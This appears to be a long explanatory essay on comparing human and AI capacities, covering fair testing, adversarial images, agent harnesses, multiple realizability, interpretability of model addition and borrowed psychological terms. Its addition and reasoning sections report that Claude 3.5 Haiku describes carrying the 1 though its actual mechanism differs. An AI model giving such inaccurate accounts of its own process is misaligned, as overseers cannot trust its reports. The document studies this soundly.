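The altered alphabet showed how much the original success depended on familiar material, but the drop in scores alone doesn't show which ability failed. A tester could check by asking the model only which letter comes two places after A in the new order. If the model answers correctly but still fails the puzzle, difficulty with counting doesn't explain the failure. If it answers incorrectly, the puzzle is a poor test of analogy for that model.

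Voudouris and colleagues want to take this double caution from animal research. Early studies suggested that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects. An experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. The dogs often failed to find the reward. Later work showed that the container distracted them, and several independent tests now suggest that dogs can track hidden objects. One lesson is to use more than one kind of test before denying that a subject has a capacity, and to check what else the task demands of that subject.

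Language models have an equivalent of the distracting container. A model receives text as tokens, and common numbers such as 100 and 99 may each form a single token, so a long number may be split unevenly. This makes sums such as 100100100 + 999999 harder for the model than they look to us. Models do much better when researchers reduce this tokenization problem.

The other lesson, from Clever Hans, is that researchers should try to rule out every easier route to the right answer before crediting a subject with a capacity, even if the performance is impressive. Voudouris and colleagues ask for both precautions at once, because correcting for one error makes the other more likely.

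### Pictures that fool machines

Adversarial images, which are designed to make an image-recognition system go wrong, are a good test of these competing warnings. In a famous example, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Researchers added a pattern of noise too faint for people to notice, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

Voudouris and colleagues see such failures as a case of Clever Hans. The networks had seemed to recognise objects as people do, but they were mostly relying on superficial features such as texture. Firestone and Buckner suspect the comparison was unfair. A network receives the exact value of every pixel, whereas a person looks at a screen with imperfect eyes. Some of the changes are too small for an ordinary display to show, so a person's failure to react to them is weak evidence of how the human mind processes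 images.

Firestone describes two experiments that tested this suspicion. In one, researchers limited the machines by passing each picture through a model of the human retina, and looked for changes to the picture that would still fool several networks. To make the networks call a cat a dog, the researchers now had to give the cat features that also looked dog-like to people, and people who saw the picture briefly tended to call it a dog.

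In the other experiment, Zhou and Firestone limited people to labels from the network's list. Networks confidently assign labels like "crossword puzzle" to certain patterns that look meaningless to us. A person would normally describe such a pattern as grey bars on a swirling background, but that description isn't on the network's list. When people had to choose between the network's label and others from the list, they agreed with the network more often than chance. This shows some overlap in what people and networks treat as similar. It doesn't show that people see a crossword puzzle, and agreement above chance can still be fairly weak.

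Networks' reliance on texture also depends on their training. Many networks classify a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. After researchers retrained networks on pictures in which texture did not indicate the object, the networks began to classify such pictures as cats.

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that adversarial changes exploit features that people don't notice but that help to classify ordinary photographs. Buckner cites this finding to ask why a system should count as less intelligent for using valid information that our eyes miss. Voudouris and colleagues cite it as evidence that the networks don't recognise objects the way humans do. These conclusions are compatible. Adversarial images matter in practice, for example when a car has to read a stop sign that a vandal has altered. They are also strong evidence against the claim that a network works as we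 do, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it can sort ordinary photographs, which it does very well.

### Who or what is taking the test

A fair test also requires deciding what the subject is. A model with tools and the same model without them are different subjects, just as a person with a calculator differs from one doing mental arithmetic.

The choice is unavoidable for current AI agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary software that writes the prompts, calls outside tools, keeps track of what has happened, and runs the model repeatedly until the task is finished. Two agents can therefore achieve very different results with the same model.

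Suppose a test consists of puzzles in which the player explores a small interactive environment and has to work out what to do. A model scores 60% with a standard harness used for every company's models, and 95% with a harness that the model's developer designed to manage its context.

Which score to use depends on the question. The 60% is the right figure for ranking models from different companies, because no company's model gets special equipment. But identical conditions may not be equally suitable, as the nested sentences showed. The 95% is better evidence of what the model can do under suitable conditions, provided that the harness only helps it retain relevant information and doesn't solve the puzzles itself. People remember their earlier moves without extra software. A model whose weights stay fixed has to find that information in its context, so helping it manage the context seems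 more like restoring an ordinary memory than providing a calculator. The higher score can't support a claim about how the model would do on its own or with another company's harness.

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, draw a more radical conclusion from such dependence. A battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb together, but none can alone. They argue that the disposition to perform a task successfully likewise belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include tools, language and other agents. They infer that intelligence is tied to particular tasks and contexts, and that we can't measure different agents' intelligence on a common scale.

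The first part of this fits the example of the two harnesses well, but it doesn't rule out comparison. We can compare two complete circuits by whether they light the bulb, or put two wires into the same circuit in turn and see which conducts better. Likewise, we can compare whole agents, or swap models within one harness, as long as we report which we did. A ranking of models in one harness may not hold in another, which is a reason to test them in several harnesses.

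*Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) points out that testing a single firefighting drone reveals little about what a swarm can do, because some abilities arise only from the drones' interaction. The paper calls for evaluation methods that work at either scale, without assuming in advance which is the right one. The same applies to a team of language models that divide up a job, whose natural human counterpart is also a team.

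Making many attempts can greatly increase the chance of success, even without cooperation. If a model solves a certain kind of problem in 1% of attempts, a hundred independent attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one solution (1 − 0.99^100). A hundred people working independently, each with a 1% chance, would do equally well, so comparing the model's 63% with one person's 1% would be misleading, unless the point is that a hundred runs cost less than employing a hundred people. The figure also assumes that someone can pick out the correct solution, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check and much harder for a business plan. Copies of one model share the same weights, so they may repeat one another's mistakes more often than a hundred different people would, in which case the true chance is below 63%.

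## When different mechanisms give the same capacity

Suppose a fair test shows that a person and a language model can both do something, and researchers then find that the person and the model do it in different ways. Some people would say that both have the same capacity, while others would say that the model merely gets the same results. Philosophers have argued about cases like this since the 1960s, usually with the octopus as their example.

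### Putnam's octopus

In the 1950s several philosophers proposed that every kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, just as water is H2O. Their standard example was pain, which they took to be activity in nerve fibres called C-fibres. On that view, a creature without the right kind of nervous system can't be in pain, however it behaves.

Hilary Putnam replied in a 1967 paper, later reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975). He argued that a defender of this theory would have to find a single physical and chemical state that occurs in the brain of every animal in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and that could never occur in a creature unable to feel pain. Any extraterrestrial that feels pain would need it too. Since the theory covers all mental states, one exception is enough to refute it. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that hunger, for instance,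 has a different physical basis in a mammal and an octopus.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion.

1. Different physical kinds of state can produce, or "realize", the same kind of mental state.
2. If so, that mental state can't be identical with any one of those physical kinds.
3. So at least some kinds of mental state are not identical with any one physical kind.

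The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics have mostly attacked the first premise or denied that the conclusion matters much. Putnam had no experiment to support the first premise. He conceded that evolution sometimes produces the same structure twice, since the octopus eye is built much like ours although it developed from different cells. Pain could be another such case, but he didn't expect this to hold for every mental state.

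Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by what causes it and what it leads to. He described an organism by a table that gives, for each combination of internal state and sensory input, the probabilities of the next state and of each movement. For example, an animal's table might include an entry that when it is thirsty and close to water, it drinks with a probability of 0.9 and then stops being thirsty. The table doesn't specify what thirst is made of, so either nerve cells or transistors could realize it. For pain, he added that the organism must have something like preferences, learn from experience, and have sensors that normally signal damage and whose signals rank very low in its preferences.

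If hunger or memory is a pattern of causes and effects, two systems share it whenever they share the pattern, so it seems we can compare systems with different architectures. Describing people by such patterns also lets us make predictions we would otherwise miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, in which someone in the United States sees a car accident, grabs a phone and dials 9 and then 1. We expect another 1, because the person wants help and knows the emergency number. A description of one caller's nerves and muscles wouldn't give us a rule that covers other callers, because they learned the number and move their fingers in different ways.

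The fact that a silicon system could have a capacity doesn't show that any particular one does. Passing a test also requires much less than sharing Putnam's whole machine table. He treated similar behaviour as some reason to suspect a similar functional organisation and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details.

David Lewis defended the brain-state theory by applying it to each kind of creature separately, so that pain can be one physical state in people and another in octopuses. In the same way, two different numbers can both be "the winning lottery number" if they won in different weeks. Later defenders often point to temperature, which is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas but a somewhat different quantity in a solid, where the molecules can only vibrate in place. Even a vacuum without any molecules can have a temperature.

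We can compare the temperatures of gases and solids because the same laws apply to both. Heat flows from the hotter body to the cooler one, for example, whatever they are made of. The word "brittle" is less useful for comparison because, as the philosopher Colin Klein noted, little of what materials scientists discover about brittle steel holds for brittle glass. So systems with different mechanisms can still be compared, but it matters a great deal whether findings about one carry over to the other. When a brain and a language model share a capacity, findings about it may carry over, as they do for temperature, or mostly fail to, as they do for brittleness.

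### Sameness depends on the description

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, suspect that Putnam's octopus only looks like a case of one mental state with two physical bases. We call a person and an octopus both "hungry" because we describe hunger coarsely, as whatever makes an animal look for food, but we describe their brains finely enough to notice every difference. A small table shows this mismatch, with a rough description of the nervous systems added for illustration.

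| | Coarse description | Fine description |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Both animals look for food | They seek different foods, in different ways and conditions |
| Nervous system | In both, nerve signals that reflect a lack of food trigger feeding | The parts and their wiring differ |

The hunger and the nervous systems are both the same on the coarse description (left column) and both different on the fine one (right column). We get the same state with different mechanisms only if we describe hunger coarsely and the nervous systems finely.

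Bechtel and Mundale think it makes little sense to ask whether two things are the same without saying for what purpose, and they don't say which grain is correct. The human and the octopus may count as being in the same state if the purpose is to predict that an animal will approach food, but not if it is to predict what the animal will eat.

They also argue that research across species and individuals would make little progress if the same mental function had unrelated mechanisms in different brains. Korbinian Brodmann, who published a famous map of the human brain in 1909, compared 55 species of mammal and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded. Much of what researchers know about human vision comes from experiments on macaque monkeys. Brain-imaging studies average the results of many people, and the averages would show very little if everyone's brain did the same task in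 a different place.

This evidence is good for mammals, whose brains share a common ancestry, but much weaker for octopuses and almost irrelevant to transformers. Bechtel and Mundale themselves restrict the claim to organic life. The point about grain does apply to machines. Someone can truthfully make a brain and a language model look alike by calling both of them networks that learn by changing the strength of connections, or make them look different by listing the chemicals at a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells.

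Even among people, the mechanisms may vary more than Bechtel and Mundale allow. Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, discusses what biologists call degeneracy, in which structurally different parts can perform the same function. Imaging studies often find that a task activates different areas in different people, or in one person on different occasions. Some of these differences may be noise or reflect a different way of doing the task, and Figdor separates the cases that count as multiple realization from those that don't. But the cases come from neuroscientists' own descriptions of brains, so they can't be explained by philosophers choosing mismatched levels of detail.

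### When a different mechanism counts

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro tried to say exactly which differences matter. Levin, in a review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, their 2016 book, quotes their four conditions for saying that two things, A and B, have the same function but realize it differently. In simpler words:

1. One way of classifying things puts A and B in the same class.
2. Another way of classifying them puts A and B in different classes.
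3. The features that separate A from B in the second scheme are among those that put them together in the first.
4. The difference between A and B is distinct from the ordinary variation among members of the shared class.

Polger and Shapiro say that two things must be "differently the same" to realize one function in different ways, and they illustrate this with corkscrews. A waiter's corkscrew has one hinged lever and another common type has two. Both pull corks using their different levers, so they realize the same function in different ways. A steel and an aluminium corkscrew of the same design don't, because the metal makes no difference to how the cork comes out.

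The fourth condition rules out a famous case that seemed to show the same capacity in a different part of the brain. Experimenters rerouted the nerves of young ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The animals could still see, but they were worse than normal ferrets at telling visual patterns apart, and the cells in their hearing area had partly rearranged themselves to resemble those of a normal visual area. So the differences in the ferrets' brains merely matched the differences in how well they could see, and their brains were most normal where their sight was most normal.

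Shapiro had earlier posed a dilemma for anyone who claims that different mechanisms give the same capacity. If the mechanisms don't differ in ways that matter for the task, they count as one mechanism. If they do, the two systems will have little in common except that both perform the task, and any laws that cover both will be "numbingly dull". For example, all mousetraps can catch mice, but little else is true of mousetraps in general.

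Functionalists, who like Putnam define mental states by their causes and effects, and other defenders of multiple realization have several replies. Ken Aizawa points out that differences between parts can cancel out exactly. A 12-volt battery connected to a 6-ohm resistor gives a current of 2 amperes, and so does a 6-volt battery connected to a 3-ohm resistor. Voltage and resistance both affect the current, and both differ between the two circuits, but the current is the same. Shapiro's dilemma seems to overlook such cases. Mazviita Chirimuuta adds that living things maintain their functions while their parts constantly change, and that Polger and Shapiro's fourth condition would probably exclude many of these cases, although biologists find them important.

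Levin accepts most of their criticism of Putnam but worries that they make identity too easy to achieve. They say one can't assume that a machine with a mind like ours would have parts relevantly different from a brain's. But if electronic circuits can be "relevantly similar" to nerve tissue, the similarity is so abstract that it looks like the kind functionalists believed in all along.

Cao (2022), by contrast, accepts in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that function defines the mind, and argues that this leaves few materials that could realize one. Engineered examples such as mousetraps have one clear purpose, whereas a brain's information processing is intertwined with its metabolism. Neurons also influence each other through means other than electrical pulses, such as the gas nitric oxide, and cells called astrocytes help regulate their connections. A material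 that reproduced all these effects at the right speed might have to be very like brain tissue. But Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about whether other materials could realize very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because far fewer properties matter there. This seems right, so arguments about whether a machine could have a human mind settle little about whether it can perform a specific task such as addition.

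### Adding 36 and 59

Addition is a good test case because everyone agrees on the right answer and researchers have studied how a language model reaches it.

In the written method, 6 plus 9 is 15, so the pupil writes 5 and carries 1. Then 3 plus 5 plus the carried 1 is 9, so the answer is 95.

Many people add differently in their heads. One person adds the tens first to get 80, then adds 15. Another turns 59 into 60, gets 96 and takes away 1. A third pictures the written column. Psychologists study these methods by timing people and asking them how they got the answer. Adults know most single-digit sums by heart, although they sometimes count up or split a number instead. They take longer and make more mistakes when the digits are large or the sum requires a carry. So even among humans, addition uses several mechanisms, sometimes within one person.

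Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds these numbers without writing out any steps. They first built a replacement for part of the network that imitates the original using 30 million units called features, many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as a particular word or idea. They then traced which features influence which others in producing an answer.

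Because the replacement is an imperfect copy, such a trace is only a hypothesis, so the researchers tested it by changing the original model. For example, Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace suggested that it gets from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and switched on those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The two-step route also ran alongside a shortcut, so more than one mechanism may contribute to even a single answer.

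*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, with no step that corresponds to carrying the 1. One path estimates the rough size of the answer. The other works out the last digit exactly from the final 6 and 9. If the first path puts the answer between 91 and 99 and the second gives a last digit of 5, only 95 fits.

When the model is asked how it got the answer, however, its explanation describes carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own method for doing it. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence about its mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues say that the tracing gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captures only a small part of what happens inside the model.

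Other studies describe the arithmetic in terms of shapes. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, describes an addition module that represents numbers as positions on several circles. On a circle with ten positions, 6 + 8 lands on 4, just as a clock hand starts again after twelve. The same sum also lands on 4 on a circle with five positions, and on 0 on a circle with two. The module computes all of these positions at once. Small circles can't distinguish 14 from 24, so something else must track the number's size. A helix could combine the two, with the height giving the number's size and the position around the coil giving its last digit. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, reports that a team found numbers arranged in such a helix in three language models. One of them, GPT-J, got 80.5% of two-digit sums right.

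### Whether that is the same capacity

A person and Haiku can both add two numbers, so at a coarse level of description they have the same capacity, at least for two-digit numbers. At a slightly finer level, their methods are still broadly similar, since a person who adds the tens and units separately also handles the last digit apart from the rest. Their individual steps differ, because the person carries, while the model combines the last digit with a rough estimate of the sum.

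By Polger and Shapiro's conditions, this looks like a genuine case of one function with two mechanisms. Both count as adders in arithmetic, but they belong to different classes because they add by different steps. The third condition holds because those steps produce the correct sum. The difference also goes beyond the variation in speed and accuracy found among adders of one type.

The mechanism becomes important when we want to predict mistakes. The table shows what would follow from one slip in each method.

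| Sum | Correct answer | Carrying method, carry forgotten | Two paths, estimate ten too low | Two paths, estimate ten too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | 95 | 85 | 85 | 105 |
| 32 + 57 | 89 | No carry to forget | 79 | 99 |

We can't tell which method produced a single wrong answer of 85, but we can tell from the pattern of errors over many sums. Forgetting a carry makes the answer too low, and happens only in sums that need one. A poor estimate can make the answer too high or too low, whether or not the sum needs a carry. Timing should differ too, because a person slows down for a carry, while a model that answers directly runs through the same layers for every sum of the same length.

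The methods also differ in how well they extend to larger numbers. Someone who can carry can add two 20-digit numbers on paper, because the same step works at every place. Two paths that supply only a rough size and a last digit would fail on such a sum, since the rough size would have to be correct to within a few units in a number of 20 or 21 digits. A model also needs a way to compute the middle digits, such as the separate groups of neurons for each place that Baeumel and colleagues found. If "addition" means adding any two whole numbers, two systems that do equally well on two-digit sums may not have the same capacity.

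*Rune article companion*, published by Videla on a personal website, reports a small experiment that hints at what such a failure looks like. One of Meta's Llama models had to continue a sequence of 15-digit numbers that went up by one. It handled ordinary steps, but after 314582706999999 it tended to repeat that number instead of moving on to 314582707000000. In the most favourable condition with such a long carry, it was right less than 19% of the time. People make mistakes at carries too, but few people who can count would write the same number twice believing they had added one. The evidence comes from one informal study of counting, not of adding two numbers, so it shows a type of error worth looking for more than it establishes a fact about Llama.

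Shapiro's complaint about dull laws is partly right here. The generalizations that hold for both the person and the model come mainly from arithmetic. If both add correctly, both will give the same answer to 36 + 59 as to 59 + 36. But we can't infer anything about Haiku from the fact that a pupil forgets carries. Dull laws are still sometimes enough. A shop that wants correct bills can compare its cashier's sums with a machine's, as long as it tests both on the range of sums they will meet.

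### Measuring whether two systems are alike inside

Researchers can trace the steps of a two-digit sum, but not the steps of most of what a brain or a large model does. They often compare representations instead, which are the patterns of activity each system produces in response to words or pictures. This is difficult because nothing in the model corresponds to a particular neuron. A brain scan might give 5,000 measurements for the word "dog" and a model 8,000 numbers, with no reason to match the first measurement to the first number.

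Representational similarity analysis avoids the problem by comparing distances. For each system, the researcher takes every pair of items and measures how much the system's responses to them differ. This produces a table of distances for each system, and the tables can be compared even if the systems have nothing physical in common.

| Pair | Distance in the person | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
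| Cat and dog | 2 | 1 |
| Dog and wolf | 1 | 3 |
| Cat and wolf | 3 | 2 |
| Cat and car | 8 | 10 |
| Dog and car | 9 | 9 |
| Wolf and car | 10 | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.91, which sounds like strong agreement. If we use only the order of the distances, another common choice, the correlation falls to 0.60. The person and the model agree on the nearest neighbour of only one item in four, about what we would expect by chance. For example, the dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf for the person and the cat for the model. If we leave out the car, the ordinary correlation between the remaining distances is −0.5.

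All of these results are valid. The person and the model both separate animals from cars, but they relate the animals to one another differently. A measure that weights large distances heavily mostly picks up the shared separation, while a measure of nearest neighbours picks up the different relations among the animals.

### Do large models converge?

Several AI researchers believe that models' representations become more alike as the models improve. According to a strong version of this idea, called the platonic representation hypothesis since 2024, different models approach one shared representation of reality. If that is true, and people's representations also resemble it, then comparisons between brains and models can be based on similar representations as well as equal scores.

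Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, provide some of the evidence for convergence. They showed language models a few examples, then gave them descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word each one described. They recorded the model's internal response to each description and used these responses to build tables of distances between concepts.

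The first finding was that LLaMA3-70B's table hardly depended on which examples the model had seen, once there were enough of them. The table it produced after one example correlated at 0.80 with the one it produced after 120, and after 24 examples the correlation was 0.97. Xu and colleagues then compared LLaMA3-70B's table with those of 66 other models. Models that found the right word more than 70% of the time had similar tables, while those that were right less than half the time had tables that differed from one another. The more closely a model's table matched LLaMA3-70B's, the better the model did on a range of language and reasoning tests, with a correlation of 0.83.

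This result supports convergence among language models, but it doesn't show why they converge. Overlapping training text is an obvious alternative explanation, as it was for the correlations between models' test scores. The models may share habits of human writing more than a picture of the world. Using one strong model as the standard also makes the result less surprising, since other strong models are likely to resemble it in size and training. A more demanding test would compare a model that learned only from text with one that learned only from pictures.

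Xu and colleagues also compared the models with people, and how much more human LLaMA3-70B looked than an older technique depended on the measure. In one comparison, people had rated how similar pairs of words are. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the similarities inside LLaMA3-70B, but only 0.51 with those from the older technique, which assigns each sense of a word a fixed list of numbers. In another, people had seen pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. LLaMA3-70B's distances predicted their choice 52.4% of the time, only slightly more often than the older technique's 49.7%, where guessing would give 33%. The use of pictures may explain part of the difference between the two results. The researchers also report that the model's representations align closely with patterns of activity in the human brain.

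Even a very high correlation wouldn't identify the mechanism, because a table of distances doesn't show what a system does with its representations. The result can also depend on which part of the system we measure. For example, a model might add numbers using two paths, one that estimates size and one that finds the last digit. In the size path, the distance between 36 and 37 is 1, between 36 and 46 is 10, and between 37 and 46 is 9. In the last-digit path, the same three distances are 1, 0 and 1. The correlation between these two sets of distances is about −0.59. A researcher who measured one path in one model and the other path in an identical model would conclude that the models represent numbers in opposite ways.

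## Psychological words borrowed for machines

Engineers say that language models attend, remember, hallucinate and reason. Psychologists already used these words, often in several senses, and the older senses shape what people expect of the machine. Someone who hears that a model "pays attention" may assume that it can get distracted or tired. Whether a comparison with people is sound depends on which of these expectations hold for the model. "Addition" is a fairly safe word to use of a machine because everyone agrees on what counts as adding 36 and 59.

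### Attention as a formula

In a transformer, attention is an exact calculation. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues made it the basis of the first transformer, a translation model, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Most earlier translation networks processed a sentence one word at a time and used attention only as an aid.

For each token, a layer uses its learned weights to produce three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on, and mixes their values together, giving more to those whose keys match well. For all tokens at once, the calculation is

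softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

- Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row per token.
- QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of tokens. Each score is the first number in the query times the first number in the key, plus the second times the second, and so on.
- d is the number of entries in a query or key. Long lists tend to produce large scores, which would make training difficult, and dividing by √d counteracts this.
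- Softmax turns a token's scores into shares that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total.

Suppose the text consists of the two tokens "river" and "bank", with these made-up numbers:

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 10, 0 |
| bank | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 10 |

The query for "bank" scores 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 4 with the key for "river", and 2 × 0 + 0 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2 with its own key. Dividing by √4 gives 2 and 1. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, the shares are 7.39/10.11 = 0.73 for "river" and 0.27 for "bank". The result for "bank" is 0.73 × (10, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 10) = (7.3, 2.7). It contains much of the information from "river", which may help later layers represent "bank" as the side of a river rather than a lender.

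A model that predicts the next token must not use information from later tokens, so the software sets their attention scores to minus infinity, which makes their shares 0. "River" therefore has a share of 1 for itself, and its result is (10, 0). Each layer runs several of these attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, with different queries, keys and values. The first transformer had eight heads in each layer.

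### Attention in people

*Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) describes the core of attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources. Psychologists use the word "attention" for several abilities.

- Vigilance is staying alert. Drowsy people who have to keep a ball inside an area of a screen do badly for long stretches, but a reward or some novelty can improve their performance.
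- Spatial attention favours a place. People who stare at the centre of a screen, expecting a pattern on one side, do worse when it appears on the other.
- Feature attention favours a property, such as the colour blue, wherever it appears.
- Executive control directs attention between tasks. People usually do worse just after a switch from one task to another.

In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, many people who were counting passes in a video of basketball players didn't notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. *Attention* (Kaldas, 2022) uses this case to compare definitions of attention. If attention is a filter, the viewers filtered out the gorilla as irrelevant. If it is a competition for processing, the ball outcompeted the gorilla. If it is selection for action, the viewers took in only what they needed for counting. The idea of a spotlight on one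 location explains less, because the ball passed directly in front of or behind the gorilla, so the spotlight must have crossed the gorilla.

The transformer's calculation shares one feature with these abilities and lacks most of the rest.

| | Attention in people | Attention in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal weighting of inputs | Yes. People process what they attend to more fully. | Yes. Each token gets a different share. |
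| Limited capacity | Favouring one thing leaves less processing for others. | The shares add up to 1, but the software processes every token anyway. |
| Effort | Attention flags on dull tasks, and reward can restore it. | The calculation is the same for dull and interesting text. |
| Selection for action | Attention picks out what a person needs for the task in hand. | A head passes on an average. The model picks a token only after the last layer. |

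Limited capacity is the row most open to dispute. Lindsay connects the softmax with limited resources, since a larger share for one token leaves less for the others. If one relevant token has a score of 5 and ten irrelevant ones have a score of 0, the relevant one gets 94% of the total. With a thousand irrelevant tokens, it gets 13%. Vaswani and colleagues note that averaging blurs information and use several heads partly for this reason. The limit applies to shares in an average and doesn't reduce the amount of computation. The software calculates every score, even those that lead to a share near zero, and doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of token pairs to score.

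This difference changes what we should expect in a case like the gorilla's. Suppose a model has to count the passes from a written commentary on the game that includes one sentence about a gorilla. Its answer may not mention the gorilla. But if someone then asks about gorillas, the new question produces new queries, and the keys and values for that sentence are still available to them. Simons and Chabris's viewers could not go back to the video when they were asked increasingly specific questions about what they had seen, and almost none who failed to mention the gorilla at first mentioned it later.

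Kaldas ends by defining attention more broadly, as a set of strategies for selectively structuring cognition for further processing. He accepts that a suitably equipped security camera can monitor, orient and track. A transformer's attention probably fits the definition too, if we count the model's processing as cognition. But since the definition also covers security cameras, meeting it gives us little reason to expect a transformer's attention to share other features of human attention.

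### Memory, hallucination and reasoning

"Memory" can mean several things even within a single chat program. It can mean the context window, which contains the text the model is working on, or the weights, which contain what the model learned in training. In many programs, it can also mean notes about a user that the program saves and copies into later conversations. Vaswani and colleagues use the word for the processed source sentence that their network uses as it generates a translation.

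The context window is the nearest equivalent of working memory, since both keep information available for the current task. But people can keep only a few items in mind, while a recent model's window can hold a long book word for word. Information also enters them differently. Lindsay describes experiments in which people had trouble recalling a list of words they had memorised while doing a second task, whereas a token enters the context window whatever else the model is doing.

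The weights are more like general knowledge. A person can know that Paris is the capital of France without remembering when they learned it, and a model's weights normally contain no usable record of when it learned something. Episodic memory, the ability to remember particular events in one's own past, has no close equivalent in either store. The saved notes come closest, although they are more like a diary. A user who asks "Does it remember me?" needs to know which of these stores the answer refers to.

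In people, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there. In a language model, it is usually a false or invented statement presented as fact, such as a reference to an article that nobody wrote. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, trace the computing term back to 1982, when it meant that a program had completely misread a text without giving any sign of error. In image processing, it later became a term of praise for programs that added literally false but useful details, for instance to faces.

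"Hallucination" still fits in its old sense of an error that comes without warning, because an invented reference can look exactly like a real one. The comparison with human hallucination fits much less well, since a model that only receives text has no senses to deceive it. The word also suggests a breakdown, but the model produces real and invented references by the same general procedure, predicting likely tokens, so there may be no separate fault to repair.

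Jason Wei and colleagues popularised "chain-of-thought" prompting, which gets a model to write intermediate steps before its answer. As LaCroix and colleagues point out, Wei's paper leaves open whether the network is actually "reasoning", but its title says that the method "elicits reasoning".

When people reason, they reach a conclusion by steps that support it. We also tend to assume that the steps they report are the ones they took, which isn't always true even of people. Writing out steps often helps a model reach the right answer, but the steps are less reliable as a record of its method. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 didn't match how it added. Researchers can test how much an answer depends on the written steps by changing one of them. If the answer never changes, it probably didn't depend on the steps.

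A test of whether machines reason or think should be one that people could pass. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, cites an argument by Shojaee and colleagues that certain models can't think because their accuracy collapses on complex tasks. Wilson replies that human brains have limits on complexity too, and nobody denies that people think.

### Whom the words mislead

A common complaint about psychological words for machines is that they make machines sound too human. Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, add that the borrowing goes both ways. AI researchers took "learning", "memory" and "attention" from the study of minds, and brain scientists took "encoding", "storage", "retrieval" and "information processing" from computing. In Floridi and Nobre's view, borrowing from computing leads researchers to treat the brain as a mere calculator.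 A researcher may find that activity in some brain area tracks a variable in a mathematical model, and then write as if the brain were running the equations. Bender (2024) reports a similar complaint by Baria and Cross, that comparing minds with computers makes minds seem simpler than they are and computers wiser.

Floridi and Nobre say the two meanings of "attention" may be as unrelated as the two meanings of "bank". This goes a little too far, since both kinds of attention weight inputs unequally depending on context. LaCroix and colleagues also give a counterexample to their warning about brain science. Behaviourist work on how animals learn from reward influenced a family of learning algorithms. Neuroscientists then used those algorithms to explain the activity of dopamine-releasing neurons, which seems to reflect the difference between expected and actual reward. Borrowing in both directions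 helped here, perhaps because the borrowed terms came with equations that researchers could test.

Floridi and Nobre don't expect anyone to reform the language, but they hope that better understanding will make the words harmless, as happened with "horsepower". James Watt needed to persuade customers that his steam engines could outperform horses, so he measured how fast a horse could lift a weight. Today nobody takes the word to mean that an engine works like a horse. But power is a physical quantity that horses and engines both have, so Watt's comparison was true from the start. Human and machine "attention" have no such common unit, and learning more about them won't necessarily provide one.

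In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Shevlin and Halina (2019) urge caution only with certain words. They consider "memory" unlikely to cause confusion, because its computing and psychological senses have separate histories, and "learning" broad enough for both uses. Their view of "memory" looks less safe now that chat programs advertise having one. Shevlin and Halina worry more about what they call rich psychological concepts, such as perception, agency and theory of mind (the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others).

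Shevlin and Halina's main example is ToMnet, a 2018 network that learned to predict how simple agents would move around a grid. It passed a false-belief test, which requires predicting the behaviour of an agent with a mistaken belief about its surroundings. Psychologists would say that ToMnet reads behaviour without attributing beliefs to anyone. Shevlin and Halina still consider the result important because it shows that a system can pass traditional tests without attributing beliefs. Psychologists had suspected this about animals but couldn't prove it, since they never know everything an animal has learned.

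Psychologically rich words also suggest moral conclusions. If engineers call a program an "intrinsically motivated agent", a reader may infer that it has desires or bears responsibility. Familiar words can hide what is new about a machine, so Shevlin and Halina think some systems may need new terms.

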